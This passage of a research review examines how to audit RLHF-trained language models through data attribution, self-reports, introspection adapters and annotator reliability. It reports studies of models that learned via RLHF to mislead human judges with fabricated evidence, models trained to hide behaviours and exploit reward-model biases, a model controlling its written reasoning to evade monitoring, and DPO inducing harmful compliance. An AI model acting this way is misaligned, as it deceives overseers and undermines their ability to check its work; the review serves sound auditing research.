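The models improved on ethics, failing to recognise 38.3% of wrong actions after PPO and 40.3% after DPO, compared with 56.8% before training. The stereotype score rose from less than 0.4 to more than 0.8 on a scale where 1 means agreeing with every stereotype. Most of this rise happened during supervised fine-tuning, when the models were trained only on the chosen responses.

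The two main results may have the same cause. In the ethics test, the researchers described an action and asked whether it was wrong, and the correct answer was always yes. In the stereotype test, they asked whether the model agreed with a prejudiced statement, and "yes" counted as bias. A model that had become more likely to say yes would improve on the first test and get worse on the second. Li and colleagues suggest that training made the models more inclined to agree with users, but they offer this explanation only for the stereotype result. Testing the models on harmless actions too, for which the correct answer is no, would show whether they had become better at recognising wrongdoing.

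Li and colleagues used DataInf to attribute the changes to the data, with a different loss for each kind of training. In PPO, the policy learns from its own responses instead of the preference pairs, so they measured how each pair influenced the reward model's judgement of the policy's responses from before and after training. They scaled the influences so that the largest was 1 and averaged them over the dataset. The average contribution to the rise in stereotyping during supervised fine-tuning was 0.064 in Pythia 6.9B and 0.115 in Llama 7B.

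These scores are weaker evidence than the test results. Li and colleagues did not retrain any model without the pairs they had identified. They had trained all of each model's parameters, but DataInf works best with adapters, so they approximated each update with a very low-rank one. Mukherjee and colleagues found that updates from this kind of training are usually nearly full-rank, so the approximation may have discarded much of what the models learned. Li and colleagues expect similar side effects in larger models but tested none above 7 billion parameters.

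### Checking the answer by retraining

Xiao and Aranguri (2026) retrained OLMo 2 7B in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*. They chose this model because its developer had published the preference data and the versions from before and after DPO. For a given prompt, they fed both versions' responses into the pre-DPO version and recorded the difference between its internal states. They did the same with the chosen and rejected responses in each of the 378,341 preference pairs. If a pair's difference points in the same direction as the difference between the two versions' responses, the pair probably encouraged that change in behaviour.

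This method can also find behaviours that nobody thought to look for. When Xiao and Aranguri grouped prompts and pairs with similar differences, they found that DPO had taught the model to put titles in bold and to give longer replies to greetings. DPO had also made the model comply with some harmful requests that the earlier version refused. In a group of training pairs related to this change, the chosen response complied with a harmful request and the rejected one refused.

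Xiao and Aranguri then deleted the 30,000 pairs that their method ranked highest for the harmful behaviour and repeated the DPO training, which reduced harmful responses by 63%. Swapping the pairs' labels instead reduced them by 78%. Both reductions were larger than those achieved when gradient-based attribution or a language model picked the pairs. Ranking the whole dataset cost about $30, compared with $320 and $500 for the other two methods.

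This comes close to an auditable reason for the behaviour, but some of the behaviour remained after the changes. The 30,000 pairs also make up about 8% of the dataset, so the experiment doesn't show what any one of them contributed. The labels came from GPT-4o rather than human annotators. It graded responses from 20 language models, and the highest-scoring response to each prompt became the chosen one. To find out why harmful responses were chosen, an auditor would next have to examine GPT-4o's grades and the rubric it followed.

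## Can the model itself say why it behaves as it does?

Tracing a behaviour through training data requires records that usually only the developer has, but anyone who can use a chatbot can ask it why it gave a particular answer. If people could trust the reply, it would be the easiest explanation to get. To deserve that trust, it would have to be both faithful to the model's behaviour and grounded in the process it describes. Most experiments test only faithfulness.

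### Written reasoning and convincing arguments

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. The text reads like a record of how the model reached its answer, but it can leave out what determined that answer. Miles Turpin and colleagues drew attention to this problem in 2023, and Yanda Chen and colleagues found it in 2025 in models trained to reason at length. Suppose a multiple-choice question includes the line "Hint: A", and the hint makes a model switch its answer from B to A. If the written reasoning is a complete argument for A on its merits, with no mention of the hint, a reader can't tell from it why the model switched.

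*Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) notes that such studies look at what models mention without being asked. A model that left out the hint might still identify it if asked. And when written reasoning names the right influence, the model may have made a sensible guess rather than used information about its own processing.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can control its written reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol could and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. But these findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring.

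Preference training can also reward wrong explanations for being convincing. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this with a seven-billion-parameter model that answered questions about long passages and argued for each answer. They trained it with PPO, once with a reward model built from people's judgements of such arguments and once with one built from votes on Chatbot Arena (later LMArena). They also trained a second model to write programs and rewarded it when a program passed its two simplest tests, because they had seen that people usually check programs with a few simple tests.

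The team then paid 35 people to judge the answers, allowing three minutes per answer, and ten students to judge the programs, allowing ten minutes per program. They earned more for correct judgements.

| What the model learned from | Rise in the share of answers people accepted | People's error rate before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgements of arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% | 58.5% |
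| Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Simple program tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% | 45.7% |

Training barely improved the models' performance on the tasks. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, people accepted 41.0% of the wrong answers before it was trained on judgements of arguments and 65.1% afterwards. When the model was trained on Chatbot Arena votes instead, the figure rose from 46.7% to 70.2%. The trained model made up evidence or picked only the evidence that supported its answer, and its arguments were coherent despite subtle errors.

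People with more than three minutes would probably have caught more of these errors. The arguments are also offered in defence of an answer, not as descriptions of how the model reached it. But the same kind of training produces self-reports, so a convincing one isn't necessarily accurate.

### Preferences that nobody could guess

Researchers can mark a self-report right or wrong only if they know the right answer. Plunkett and colleagues therefore gave GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini preferences that they had generated at random. They fine-tuned both models on the choices of 100 characters, each of whom faced one kind of decision. Macbeth, for example, always chose between condos. The options differed in five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height, and each attribute had a random weight between −100 and 100. The character chose the option with the higher total

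$$\sum_{i=1}^{5} w_i x_i$$

where $w_i$ is the weight of attribute $i$ and $x_i$ is the option's value for that attribute, converted to a common scale.

To simplify, suppose only two attributes differ, and Macbeth's weights are −60 for floor area and 90 for natural light. A large, dim condo with values of 0.8 and 0.3 scores −21. A smaller, brighter one with values of 0.2 and 0.5 scores 33, so Macbeth chooses the smaller one. The training data included 50 choices by each character but not the weights. Because the weights were random, knowing what people usually want in a condo wouldn't reveal them.

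After training, the team collected new choices and used a regression to estimate how heavily each model weighed each attribute. They asked the models to report these weights in separate conversations, so the models couldn't infer them from their own choices. The table shows the correlations between the reported and estimated weights, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Comparison | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
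|---|---|---|
| Weights applied and weights intended | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Weights reported and weights applied | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| The same, with reports from the original models | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| The same, after training on accurate reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |

A correlation of 0.54 means that GPT-4o's self-reports account for about 29% of the variation in the weights. The reports were therefore informative, but they would have misled anyone who relied on them for a single attribute. The original models' reports were almost unrelated to the weights, which rules out general knowledge as the main explanation for the correlation.

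To improve the reports, the team trained the models on the correct weights for half of the characters and tested them on the other half. This raised GPT-4o's correlation to 0.74, which means its reports accounted for about 55% of the variation. The training also helped with characters who had never appeared in the data, such as Jean Valjean choosing a cereal, where the models had to choose the preferences themselves. GPT-4o's correlation for these characters rose from 0.46 to 0.71.

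The Jean Valjean result is closer to everyday use because nobody had implanted those preferences, but it is weaker evidence of self-knowledge. A model could use the same common sense to choose a cereal and to describe what matters in one, so its report could be fairly accurate even if it had no information about how it made the choice.

### Accurate reports and grounded ones

Plunkett and colleagues left open the possibility that, even with random preferences, training taught the models to choose and to describe their choices through two unconnected processes. The reports would then be faithful but not grounded, and they could become wrong if something changed only one of the processes.

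Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, looked for the connection inside the network. They repeated the experiment on open Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters, training an adapter on 100 characters' choices but never training the models to report weights. In the largest model, the ability to make the choices and the ability to report the weights developed at very different times.

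| Training steps | Match between choices and intended weights | Match between reports and choices |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| 3,000 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

After 1,000 training steps, the model chose much as Macbeth would but gave a poor account of what it was weighing. By 3,000 steps, its choices had improved a little and its reports had become accurate. The two versions behave almost alike, but an auditor testing the earlier one and an auditor testing the later one would reach opposite conclusions about whether the model's self-reports are useful.

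To find out what had changed, Atkinson and colleagues removed the adapter from successive layers and noted the layer at which the choices and reports stopped matching the intended weights. In the later version, they stopped matching five or six layers earlier, in a network of 64 layers. The preferences had apparently moved towards the start of the network.

The team's explanation depends on the order of a network's layers. Each layer passes its result to the next, so none can use information that a later layer adds. Suppose the parts that put information into words start around layer 40. If the adapter adds Macbeth's dislike of large condos at layer 50, it can still affect the choice between two condos, but it comes too late for those parts to use. If the adapter adds it at layer 35, the model could use it both to choose a condo and to describe the preference.

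A second experiment supports this explanation more directly, because the team controlled which layers could store the preferences. Qwen3 14B has 40 layers, and its reports were poor when the adapter covered all of them. When the team allowed the adapter to change only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers, the reports became much more accurate. A Gemma 4 model with 31 billion parameters also gave accurate reports and stored the preferences early, though its reports didn't lag behind its choices in the same way. The team can't explain why the preferences move, or why the reports of two smaller Qwen3 models, with four and eight billion parameters, tended to be the opposite of the weights they applied.

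### A test for grounding

If a report is grounded, the parts of the network that produce the choice should also help to produce the report. Atkinson and colleagues tested this on 32 pairs of small adapters. Both adapters in a pair learned the same new character's choices from the same data, but one was attached to the 1,000-step version of the model and the other to the 3,000-step version. The team kept only pairs in which both adapters chose well but only the second reported accurately.

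They then used attribution patching, a fast approximation of activation patching, to estimate how much each part of an adapter contributed to the choices and how much to the reports. They compared the two resulting lists of numbers for each adapter by cosine similarity. For instance, if three parts contributed 5, 1 and 0 to the choices and 4, 2 and 0 to the reports, the similarity would be 0.96. If they instead contributed 0, 1 and 5 to the reports, it would be 0.04.

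The average similarity was 0.34 for the adapters with accurate reports and 0.08 for the others. The contributions to reports peaked at layer 38 in both groups. The contributions to choices also peaked at layer 38 for the adapters with accurate reports, but at layer 49 for the others.

As a check, the team switched on only the parts that mattered most for one task and measured how much of the adapter's effect on the other task came back. The adapters with accurate reports needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts to recover the same share of the effect. This is good evidence that choices and reports have a common cause in these adapters.

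An auditor could in principle run this test on a report that nobody can verify, because the test doesn't involve reading the report. But it can't yet settle individual cases. The scores of the two groups overlap, and an adapter with accurate reports can have a low similarity, perhaps because it gives the right answer through an unrelated process. The 32 pairs also involve only two versions of one model, so some other difference between those versions could have contributed to the gap. And the preferences were only weighted sums of five attributes, far simpler than whatever makes a chatbot flatter its users.

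### What would have changed the answer?

Flattery and refusals are harder to describe with a list of weights, but a model can still report what its answer depended on. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, trained models to predict how their answer would change without part of the prompt. In one task, that part was a hint in a multiple-choice question. Another task used Reddit posts in which people ask whether they behaved badly, and the model had to report whether its judgement would change if the story switched between first and third person. A third concerned refusals that might depend on the user's claimed role, such as fiction writer.

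A statement like "without the hint, the answer would have been B" is close to an auditable reason, because anyone can check it by deleting the hint and asking again. But such statements cover only influences that someone has thought to ask about, and they don't explain how training made the model so responsive to hints.

The team started with Qwen3 8B and recorded how its answers changed when they removed the hint. They then trained it to give those recorded changes as explanations, with a penalty for departing from its original behaviour. Its behaviour still shifted somewhat, so some of the explanations in the training data no longer matched it. When the training data and the new behaviour implied different explanations, the model's explanation matched the new behaviour in 79% of cases for hints, 82% for the Reddit posts and 63% for refusals.

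Without the penalty, the behaviour shifted further, and the model's explanations fitted its old behaviour better than its new behaviour. Guo and colleagues think the explanations in the training data have to stay roughly right for the effect to occur. When they controlled how many explanations matched the model's current behaviour in the hint task, the effect occurred only if at least 70% did. But the effect still occurred when all the explanations described a Llama model, whose records initially agreed with Qwen's in only 53% of cases. Changes to the learning rate also produced evidence against the hypothesis.

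They also looked for a shared mechanism by copying internal states between pairs of prompts with the same hint but different answers. Copies that changed the answer tended to change the explanation by a similar amount. The correlation was 0.89 across places in the network, compared with 0.527 in the model trained without the penalty.

The model's explanations continued to match its behaviour as other training changed it, which may be the most useful result for developers. When the team added warm, empathetic conversations to the training, the model became more sycophantic, and its explanations of its responses to hints reflected the change without any new examples. Developers could therefore train a model to explain itself while they train it on other things, although each model in this study learned to explain only one kind of influence.

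### Adapters for self-description

An auditor often doesn't know which influence to ask about. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to make models answer open questions, such as whether they do anything unusual with certain prompts. They made hundreds of copies of Llama 3.3 70B and trained a different behaviour into each, such as downplaying fire risks or always choosing the cheapest home. They then trained a single adapter that could be attached to any of these copies to make it describe its own behaviour. Finally, they used DPO to favour accurate descriptions over inaccurate ones.

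The main test was AuditBench, a set of 56 models, each of which researchers had trained to behave in one of 14 worrying ways and not to admit it. An AI agent investigated each model with various tools and made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. At least one guess was right 59% of the time when the agent had the introspection adapter and 53% with the next-best tool. With the best of the earlier tools that examine a model's internal state, the figure was 44%.

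In another test, closer to the subject of human feedback, Shenoy and colleagues used a reconstruction, built on Llama 3.3 70B, of a model that researchers at Anthropic had trained to exploit the biases of reward models. The reconstruction has 52 habits that a biased reward model would score highly, all serving one aim that its training discouraged it from disclosing. In answer to 100 general questions, it described two of the habits without the adapter and 16 with it. It had learned one of the 16 by generalising, without direct training.

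None of the answers mentioned the aim of getting high scores from reward models. Each of the 16 descriptions could help a developer find a bad habit, but the aim connects the habits and would help someone predict others that the adapter missed. The adapter may have described habits one at a time because the team had trained it on models that each had one behaviour to report.

The adapters also produce many false reports. When the team attached one to the original Llama model, the model often described behaviours from the adapter's training set that it didn't have. An auditor who can't check each description could easily end up investigating a behaviour that doesn't exist.

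*Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (Kutsyk and Zieliński, 2026) tested the introspection adapter on eight versions of Qwen3 14B, seven with a hidden behaviour and one without, and found that its success was also hard to predict. When the model inserted French phrases into its English answers, every prompt produced at least one correct description in five attempts. No prompt did so for a model that switched entirely to French, which almost always confidently described some other behaviour.

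They instead train a new adapter for each model. They take the model's internal states on its own fine-tuning data, subtract the average for ordinary prompts, and treat the difference as the direction of the learned behaviour. The adapter learns to keep the internal state close to this direction while the model answers questions about itself. A second constraint keeps the model describing the behaviour in English, because a model that had learned to switch to French might otherwise just reply in French.

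| Measure | Introspection adapter | Adapter for each model |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts with at least one correct description | 39% | 66% |
| Answers that described a wrong behaviour | 59% | 29% |

A language model judged these answers, and when people checked a sample, the new method's advantage in wrong answers was smaller but still there.

Since the new adapter needs the fine-tuning data, it might only summarise what an auditor could read there. To test this, Kutsyk and Zieliński repeated the process at five points while a model was learning to switch to French, using data from the same training set each time. At most 8% of prompts produced a correct report at the first two points, before the model had learned the behaviour, and more than half did at the last three. The reports therefore depended on what the model had learned as well as on what the data contained.

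Both kinds of adapter change the model to get an answer. A correct description shows that information about the behaviour is present and that the adapter can put it into words, but not that the unmodified chatbot would give a user the same answer. It may be more accurate to treat these answers as measurements, with error rates that depend on the model, than as the model's testimony.

### Behaviours that nobody implanted

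In most of these experiments, researchers chose a behaviour, trained it into a model and checked whether the model's report matched, so they knew the right answer in advance. Production RLHF draws on the choices of many annotators, changes many behaviours at once and often produces some that nobody intended, so no one has a list of correct answers for checking a commercial chatbot's reports.

Methods that work on a model deliberately trained to misbehave can fail on one that misbehaves as a side effect of ordinary training. Wen and colleagues tested a probe that had detected flawed programs almost perfectly in a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write them. The probe did no better than chance on flawed programs from Wen's group's own model, which had become misleading through ordinary training.

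Introspection adapters also do worse on behaviours that were already in the model, as they would be when a user asks about a finished chatbot. Shenoy and colleagues studied two hidden behaviours, one of which was giving Anthropic researchers only positive feedback. When they added these behaviours after training the adapter, it reported them in 22% and 26% of answers. When the behaviours were in the model from the start, the rates fell to 8% and 10%, which was still better than the zero achieved by direct questioning.

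Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) came closest to realistic conditions in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*. They downloaded 213 fine-tuned models, most of them not built for safety research, from Hugging Face, a model-sharing website. They compared each model with the original Qwen3 14B or Gemma 3 12B on 1,523 safety-related prompts to see whether it had become more or less willing to help with harmful requests, in categories such as fraud and cyberattacks.

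They then trained adapters to make the models report these changes, including a new design that processes the effect of fine-tuning separately from the original model's output. The table gives accuracy on models left out of training. The possible answers were "safer", "unchanged" and "riskier".

| Method | Qwen3, familiar categories | Gemma 3, familiar categories | Qwen3, new categories | Gemma 3, new categories |
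|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always give the most common answer | 64.6% | 53.7% | 48.4% | 51.0% |
| Ask the model without an adapter | 12.9% | 29.4% | 22.3% | 31.8% |
| Probe of the internal state | 66.4% | 50.9% | 45.0% | 47.1% |
| Standard introspection adapter | 71.6% | 52.7% | 47.0% | 43.6% |
| New adapter | 72.6% | 60.6% | 56.3% | 51.9% |

Without an adapter, the models' reports were less accurate than random guessing, which would be right a third of the time. The new adapter was more accurate than always giving the most common answer, but only by about one to eight percentage points. On new categories, a standard introspection adapter did no better than always giving the most common answer.

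A probe also came close to the adapters, and it did better on average when the test used familiar models and new categories. Yoshida and colleagues acknowledge that these results don't establish a clear practical advantage for self-reports over a probe. But an adapter can also describe in words how the behaviour changed. When a language model scored these descriptions against reference reports, they scored higher than the unaided models' descriptions in every comparison.

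Even these models are a limited guide to RLHF, because their makers had fine-tuned them with adapters for many different purposes and the researchers measured only one kind of change. To test self-reports about preference training, a team could take a model whose preference data is public, use retraining to find which preference pairs cause a behaviour, and then ask the model about that behaviour.

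### People misreport their reasons too

One might object that this holds models to a standard people don't meet. In the stocking experiment Nisbett and Wilson reported in 1977, no one mentioned position as a reason. If human testimony is useful despite such errors, a model's testimony could be too.

The measured correlations offer some support for this objection. Studies of how well people can report the weights behind their own decisions have had mixed results, and Plunkett and colleagues give the highest correlation as about 0.80. GPT-4o reached 0.74, but only after training on correct answers in exactly the format of the test. Before that training, its correlation was 0.54. Outside such experiments, developers rarely have correct answers to train on.

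The objection also applies to human testimony. An annotator's account of a choice needs checking as much as a model's does, but models are easier to check. A researcher can run a model twice on prompts that differ only in a hint, but can't make a shopper forget the stockings and choose again with the order reversed. Researchers can also patch a model's internal states or retrain it from the same starting point.

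Self-reports are still useful for suggesting hypotheses. If a chatbot's answer suggests that it agrees with users who sound upset, an auditor can ask the same question in a calm tone and an upset tone and compare the replies. A correct self-report saves the auditor time, and an incorrect one does little harm as long as nobody treats it as a finding.

However, a self-report can't supply information that was missing from the training data. A model trained on Macbeth's choices might accurately report that it gives ceiling height a weight of 80, but it couldn't explain why Macbeth likes high ceilings, because a random number generator picked the weight. Annotators usually do have reasons, but if the labels don't include them, even a grounded self-report can describe only the pattern the model learned.

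## Whose judgements are in the feedback, and how reliable are they?

The labels leave out the reasons of the people who produced them, and those people were working under instructions. They may differ from the public that uses the model, and they may judge the same response differently on different days. The instructions may also lead them to record the developer's view instead of their own. An auditor needs to know which of these has happened, because the remedies differ. Hiring a more varied group won't make each person's judgements more consistent, and collecting more labels won't remove the effect of the instructions.

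### InstructGPT's annotators

Ouyang and colleagues give a fairly full account of the people whose feedback trained InstructGPT. OpenAI found its roughly 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelancing website, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. As a test, candidates flagged sensitive text, ranked responses and wrote replies to delicate prompts. The researchers compared the flags and rankings with their own and graded the writing. The rough cut-offs were 75% agreement with the researchers and a writing score of 6 out of 7. OpenAI could not legally hire by demographic group, so it asked candidates which topics or cultural groups they felt comfortable judging sensitive speech about.

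Of the nineteen annotators who answered a voluntary survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. About three-quarters were under 35, none was 65 or older, and 89% had a university degree. In a survey of 21 annotators for OpenAI's earlier paper, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), respondents were more likely to be white and American. The surveys are small, but they suggest that the annotators changed considerably between the two OpenAI projects.

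InstructGPT's annotators agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. This is the rate at which two annotators made the same choice, whereas the 73% in the boiling-water example is the share who chose response A. With a 73–27 split, two annotators picked at random make the same choice only 61% of the time (0.73² + 0.27²). If every comparison split the annotators in the same proportion, about 84% would have to favour the same response for two annotators to agree 72.6% of the time. Like the earlier 73%, the agreement rate doesn't distinguish firm disagreement from wavering. OpenAI usually paid only one person to label each comparison, so most of the training labels don't show whether another annotator would have chosen differently.

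Ouyang and colleagues tested whether the reward model had merely learned individual annotators' tastes. They divided the annotators into five groups, trained reward models on four and tested them on the fifth. The reward models predicted 69.6% of the new annotators' choices, compared with 72.4% for the annotators they were trained on. A separate set of annotators, who had not taken the screening test or supplied training data, also preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3. But these annotators came from the same vendors as the others, so neither test could reveal a preference that the whole workforce shared.

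### What the instructions added

When OpenAI collected InstructGPT's training labels, it told annotators to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluations, it told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first. An annotator who carefully followed both sets of instructions could therefore choose differently between the same two responses without changing their mind.

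The evaluation instructions required annotators to favour a response that was much more helpful and only slightly less truthful or harmless, unless it was about a high-stakes subject such as medicine or law. They also listed not being overly long or rambling as part of being helpful. If the training instructions contained a similar rule about length, it could help to explain the one-line reply about cooking beans. An annotator who likes long answers might choose a short one because the instructions required it. An auditor who found that short responses kept winning would then be wrong to conclude that this was because people like brevity.

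Instructions to annotators may also explain why InstructGPT hedges too much, one of its known faults. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed, the model replied that nobody could accurately predict the result, and listed factors such as the size of the ball. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the model hedges partly because they told annotators to reward "epistemic humility", meaning a willingness to admit uncertainty. That would be an auditable reason if someone collected new labels without the instruction, repeated the training and found that the model hedged less. They report no such test, and say the effects of different instructions need more study.

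Ouyang and colleagues write that InstructGPT reflects the preferences of its annotators, as shaped by their instructions, the paid job and the people giving the orders. It also reflects the preferences of the researchers, who wrote the instructions and settled hard cases in a shared chat room. OpenAI's customers had an influence too, because they wrote most of the prompts, and the first people on the waiting list for access were OpenAI employees. Ouyang and colleagues explicitly don't claim that any of these groups is the right source of preferences. The screening test gave the researchers further influence, since candidates who often disagreed with them were unlikely to be hired.

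### Who gives the feedback now

Companies reveal little about their current preference training, as Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) note in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) summarise reports from journalists and researchers that large AI companies outsource much of their labelling to vendors and that some platforms have tens of thousands of workers. These reports often describe low pay and insecure contracts. Public sources rarely show which workers do which tasks, so an outsider usually can't produce even a short demographic profile like the one OpenAI published for InstructGPT.

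Users supply feedback too, through the thumbs-up button in ChatGPT or votes on LMArena. They have an advantage over contractors because they know what they meant by the question. InstructGPT's annotators had to guess this from the prompt alone. But users choose whether to give feedback, and someone who asks a factual question often can't tell whether the answer is right.

Contractors face a similar difficulty with technical subjects. OpenAI generally told InstructGPT's annotators to skip prompts that needed expertise they lacked. This keeps out uninformed labels, but leaves little feedback on those subjects unless the developer also hires specialists. A doctor can judge more reliably than a layperson whether a medical answer gives the right dose, but not necessarily whether its tone is too brisk.

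In other datasets, a language model is the judge. GPT-4o provided preference ratings for the DPO training of both Tülu 3 and OLMo 2. An auditor would need to know the judge's rubric and what feedback had shaped the judge's preferences. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that a bias in such a judge could pass to a new model that never learned from the original annotators. People's judgements may therefore still influence the new model, but less visibly.

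### Does the choice of annotators change the labels?

Some of the best-known evidence comes from studies of how people label toxic text. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite Sap and colleagues, who found that annotators' beliefs and identities influenced these labels. They also cite Santy and colleagues, who found that datasets and models in language research match the judgements of Western, white, college-educated and younger people more closely than those of others. Annotators who judge harmlessness have to make similar decisions, although choosing between two chatbot responses is a different task from judging toxicity.

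Demographic groups also differ in what they say they want from AI. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale analysed written answers from the 1,500 participants in PRISM, the dataset of conversations about values. Men were 12.5 percentage points less likely than other participants to ask for a friendly, caring model. People with a graduate or professional degree were about 11 points more likely to ask for truthfulness and 11 points less likely to ask for politeness. In OpenAI's survey of InstructGPT's annotators, 37% had a master's degree. If people's choices between responses reflect such wishes, those annotators would have rewarded politeness less than the public would.

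This is a hypothesis more than a finding. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale ran many regressions without predicting the results, and describe the analysis as exploratory. People may also ask for one thing in a survey and choose another when they see two responses. A direct test would be to give several groups the same preference pairs and instructions and compare their labels.

### Did the annotator have a preference at all?

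People often answer questions on which they have no opinion. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that people's answers to the same political questions at different times were only weakly related on several issues. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that some preference labels also come from people with no opinion on the question, and that developers should identify these labels before deciding how to combine them with the rest. They place annotators' answers on a spectrum.

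| Kind of answer | What happened | What it shows about the annotator's values |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The annotator had no preference but had to answer | Nothing |
| Measurement artifact | The annotator misread the item or misunderstood the task | Nothing |
| Constructed preference | The annotator formed a view on the spot from whatever stood out | Something, but it may change with the wording |
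| Genuine preference | The annotator already held a fairly stable view | The most |

To test whether an annotator has a settled view, researchers can show them the same item again after a delay, reword it without changing its meaning, or change the order in which items appear. They can also compare the annotator's answers to different items that involve the same value. Someone with a settled view should give much the same answer each time. But two annotators can each be consistent while one takes "helpful" to mean informative and the other takes it to mean comforting. To discover this, researchers have to ask them how they understood the word.

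Few preference datasets show anyone the same item twice. In PRISM, whose participants scored responses out of 100, Ghafouri and colleagues found 683 cases where the same person had scored two nearly identical items. The scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 of them (20%). The team also used PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful it would be to answer various requests. The figure there was 36%, though the paired requests were less alike.

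In 44 of the PRISM cases, the prompt, response and model were identical each time. One annotator scored a chatbot's greeting at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and then 54. The team classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference.

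These counts cover only answers the team had already found inconsistent, so they don't measure how common non-attitudes are in preference data. The team also relied on judgements about content to classify the answers. For example, it treated inconsistent scores for greetings as non-attitudes because a greeting gives people little to have a preference about. Scores out of 100 may be less stable than choices, since an annotator in a bad mood might score both responses 20 points lower and still choose the same one.

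### Does the noise average out?

Such errors cancel out over thousands of labels if they have no particular direction. Suppose 55% of annotators prefer response A to response B, and one label in five reflects no preference. If those no-preference labels split evenly, A still receives about 54% of all labels.

| What the other fifth of the labels contain | Share of all labels favouring A |
|---|---|
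| Genuine preferences, like the rest | 55% |
| Coin flips | 54% |
| Always a choice of B | 44% |

Random empty labels narrow the gap between the two responses' rewards but don't reverse it. If the empty labels all favour B, however, the reward model learns to prefer B. Collecting more labels of the same kind would only give a more precise estimate of the 44%.

PluriHarms contains an example of each situation. Ghafouri and colleagues picked out pairs of requests they considered equivalent except in wording. For two questions about finding weaknesses in software, 22% of annotators scored the two more than 30 points apart, but the averages were 48.2 and 49.3, so the differences cancelled out. For two requests about overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls, 24% scored them that far apart, and the averages were 79.6 and 64.7, so the wording seems to have shifted the group as a whole. However,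 one researcher decided which requests were equivalent, and the annotators may have seen a real difference between ignoring a reactor's alarms and suppressing its automatic shutdown.

The paper's main evidence for a direction comes from a different measure. The team sorted the PluriHarms requests into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated for each annotator and theme

$$\text{inconsistency} = \frac{\text{variance of the annotator's ratings within the theme}}{\text{average variance of equally large random sets of their ratings}}$$

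Ghafouri and colleagues report that the less consistent half of their annotators rated requests as 13.2 points less harmful, on average, than the more consistent half did. Filtering out highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on whether a request was harmful in 18.6% of cases. If unreliable annotators are also lenient, their errors won't cancel out, and a model trained on everyone's labels will learn to be more permissive.

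But this measure doesn't involve asking anyone the same question twice. Suppose one annotator rates five requests about self-harm at 95, 90, 100, 95 and 95, and another rates them at 20, 90, 30, 95 and 40. If their other ratings are equally varied, the second annotator counts as less consistent, but may be distinguishing a worried parent's questions from requests for methods, and might give the same ratings a week later. The second annotator also has a lower average, 55 compared with 95, so some of the apparent link between inconsistency and leniency could come from people who draw finer distinctions.

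It is also unclear how much of the 18.6% comes from inconsistency. In a simulation with five annotators per request, 17 verdicts changed when the team drew annotators only from the more consistent half, and 11 changed when it used only the less consistent half. The paper doesn't explain how these counts relate to the 18.6%. The simulation also doesn't include a random half of the annotators, which would probably change some borderline verdicts too. The results are good evidence that safety labels depend on which annotators a developer keeps, but weaker evidence that the excluded annotators had no real preferences. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether removing them would produce a better reward model.

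Developers can't easily screen out inconsistent annotators when hiring, because age, education, politics and psychological traits explained almost none of the variation in consistency. They could measure consistency directly at modest cost. In the team's example, repeating 5% of the items adds $250 to a $5,000 labelling budget.

### Annotators under strain

An annotator's judgement might also depend on their working conditions. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose that people under lasting psychological strain come to prefer responses that immediately validate a user's feelings and leave practical advice for later. If many annotators work under the same conditions, their preferences could shift in the same direction.

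Their calculation shows how a small shift in the labels could become a larger shift in the model's behaviour. Suppose annotators make 20% of the labels under strain, and strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the validating response. If they would otherwise choose it half the time, its overall share rises from 50% to 53%. The Bradley–Terry formula converts this into a reward gap of 0.12. If only two responses are possible and the reference model produces them equally often, the trained policy would give the validating one 56% of the time when $\beta$ is 0.5, and 77% when $\beta$ is 0.1. All the starting numbers are illustrative, because nobody has measured them.

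Shared conditions would also make a large workforce less informative than it looks. If 1,000 annotators work in groups of 200, and the judgements within each group have a correlation of 0.1, they provide about as much information as 48 independent people. The correlation makes the size of the bias harder to estimate, though it doesn't increase the bias.

The evidence for strain comes mostly from content moderation and safety labelling, where workers have repeatedly viewed violent or abusive material with little support. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge that direct evidence about people who compare chatbot responses is limited. Conditions also vary. In OpenAI's survey of InstructGPT's annotators, 17 of the 19 respondents agreed that their pay was fair, and all 19 were glad to have done the work, although the least satisfied annotators may not have replied.

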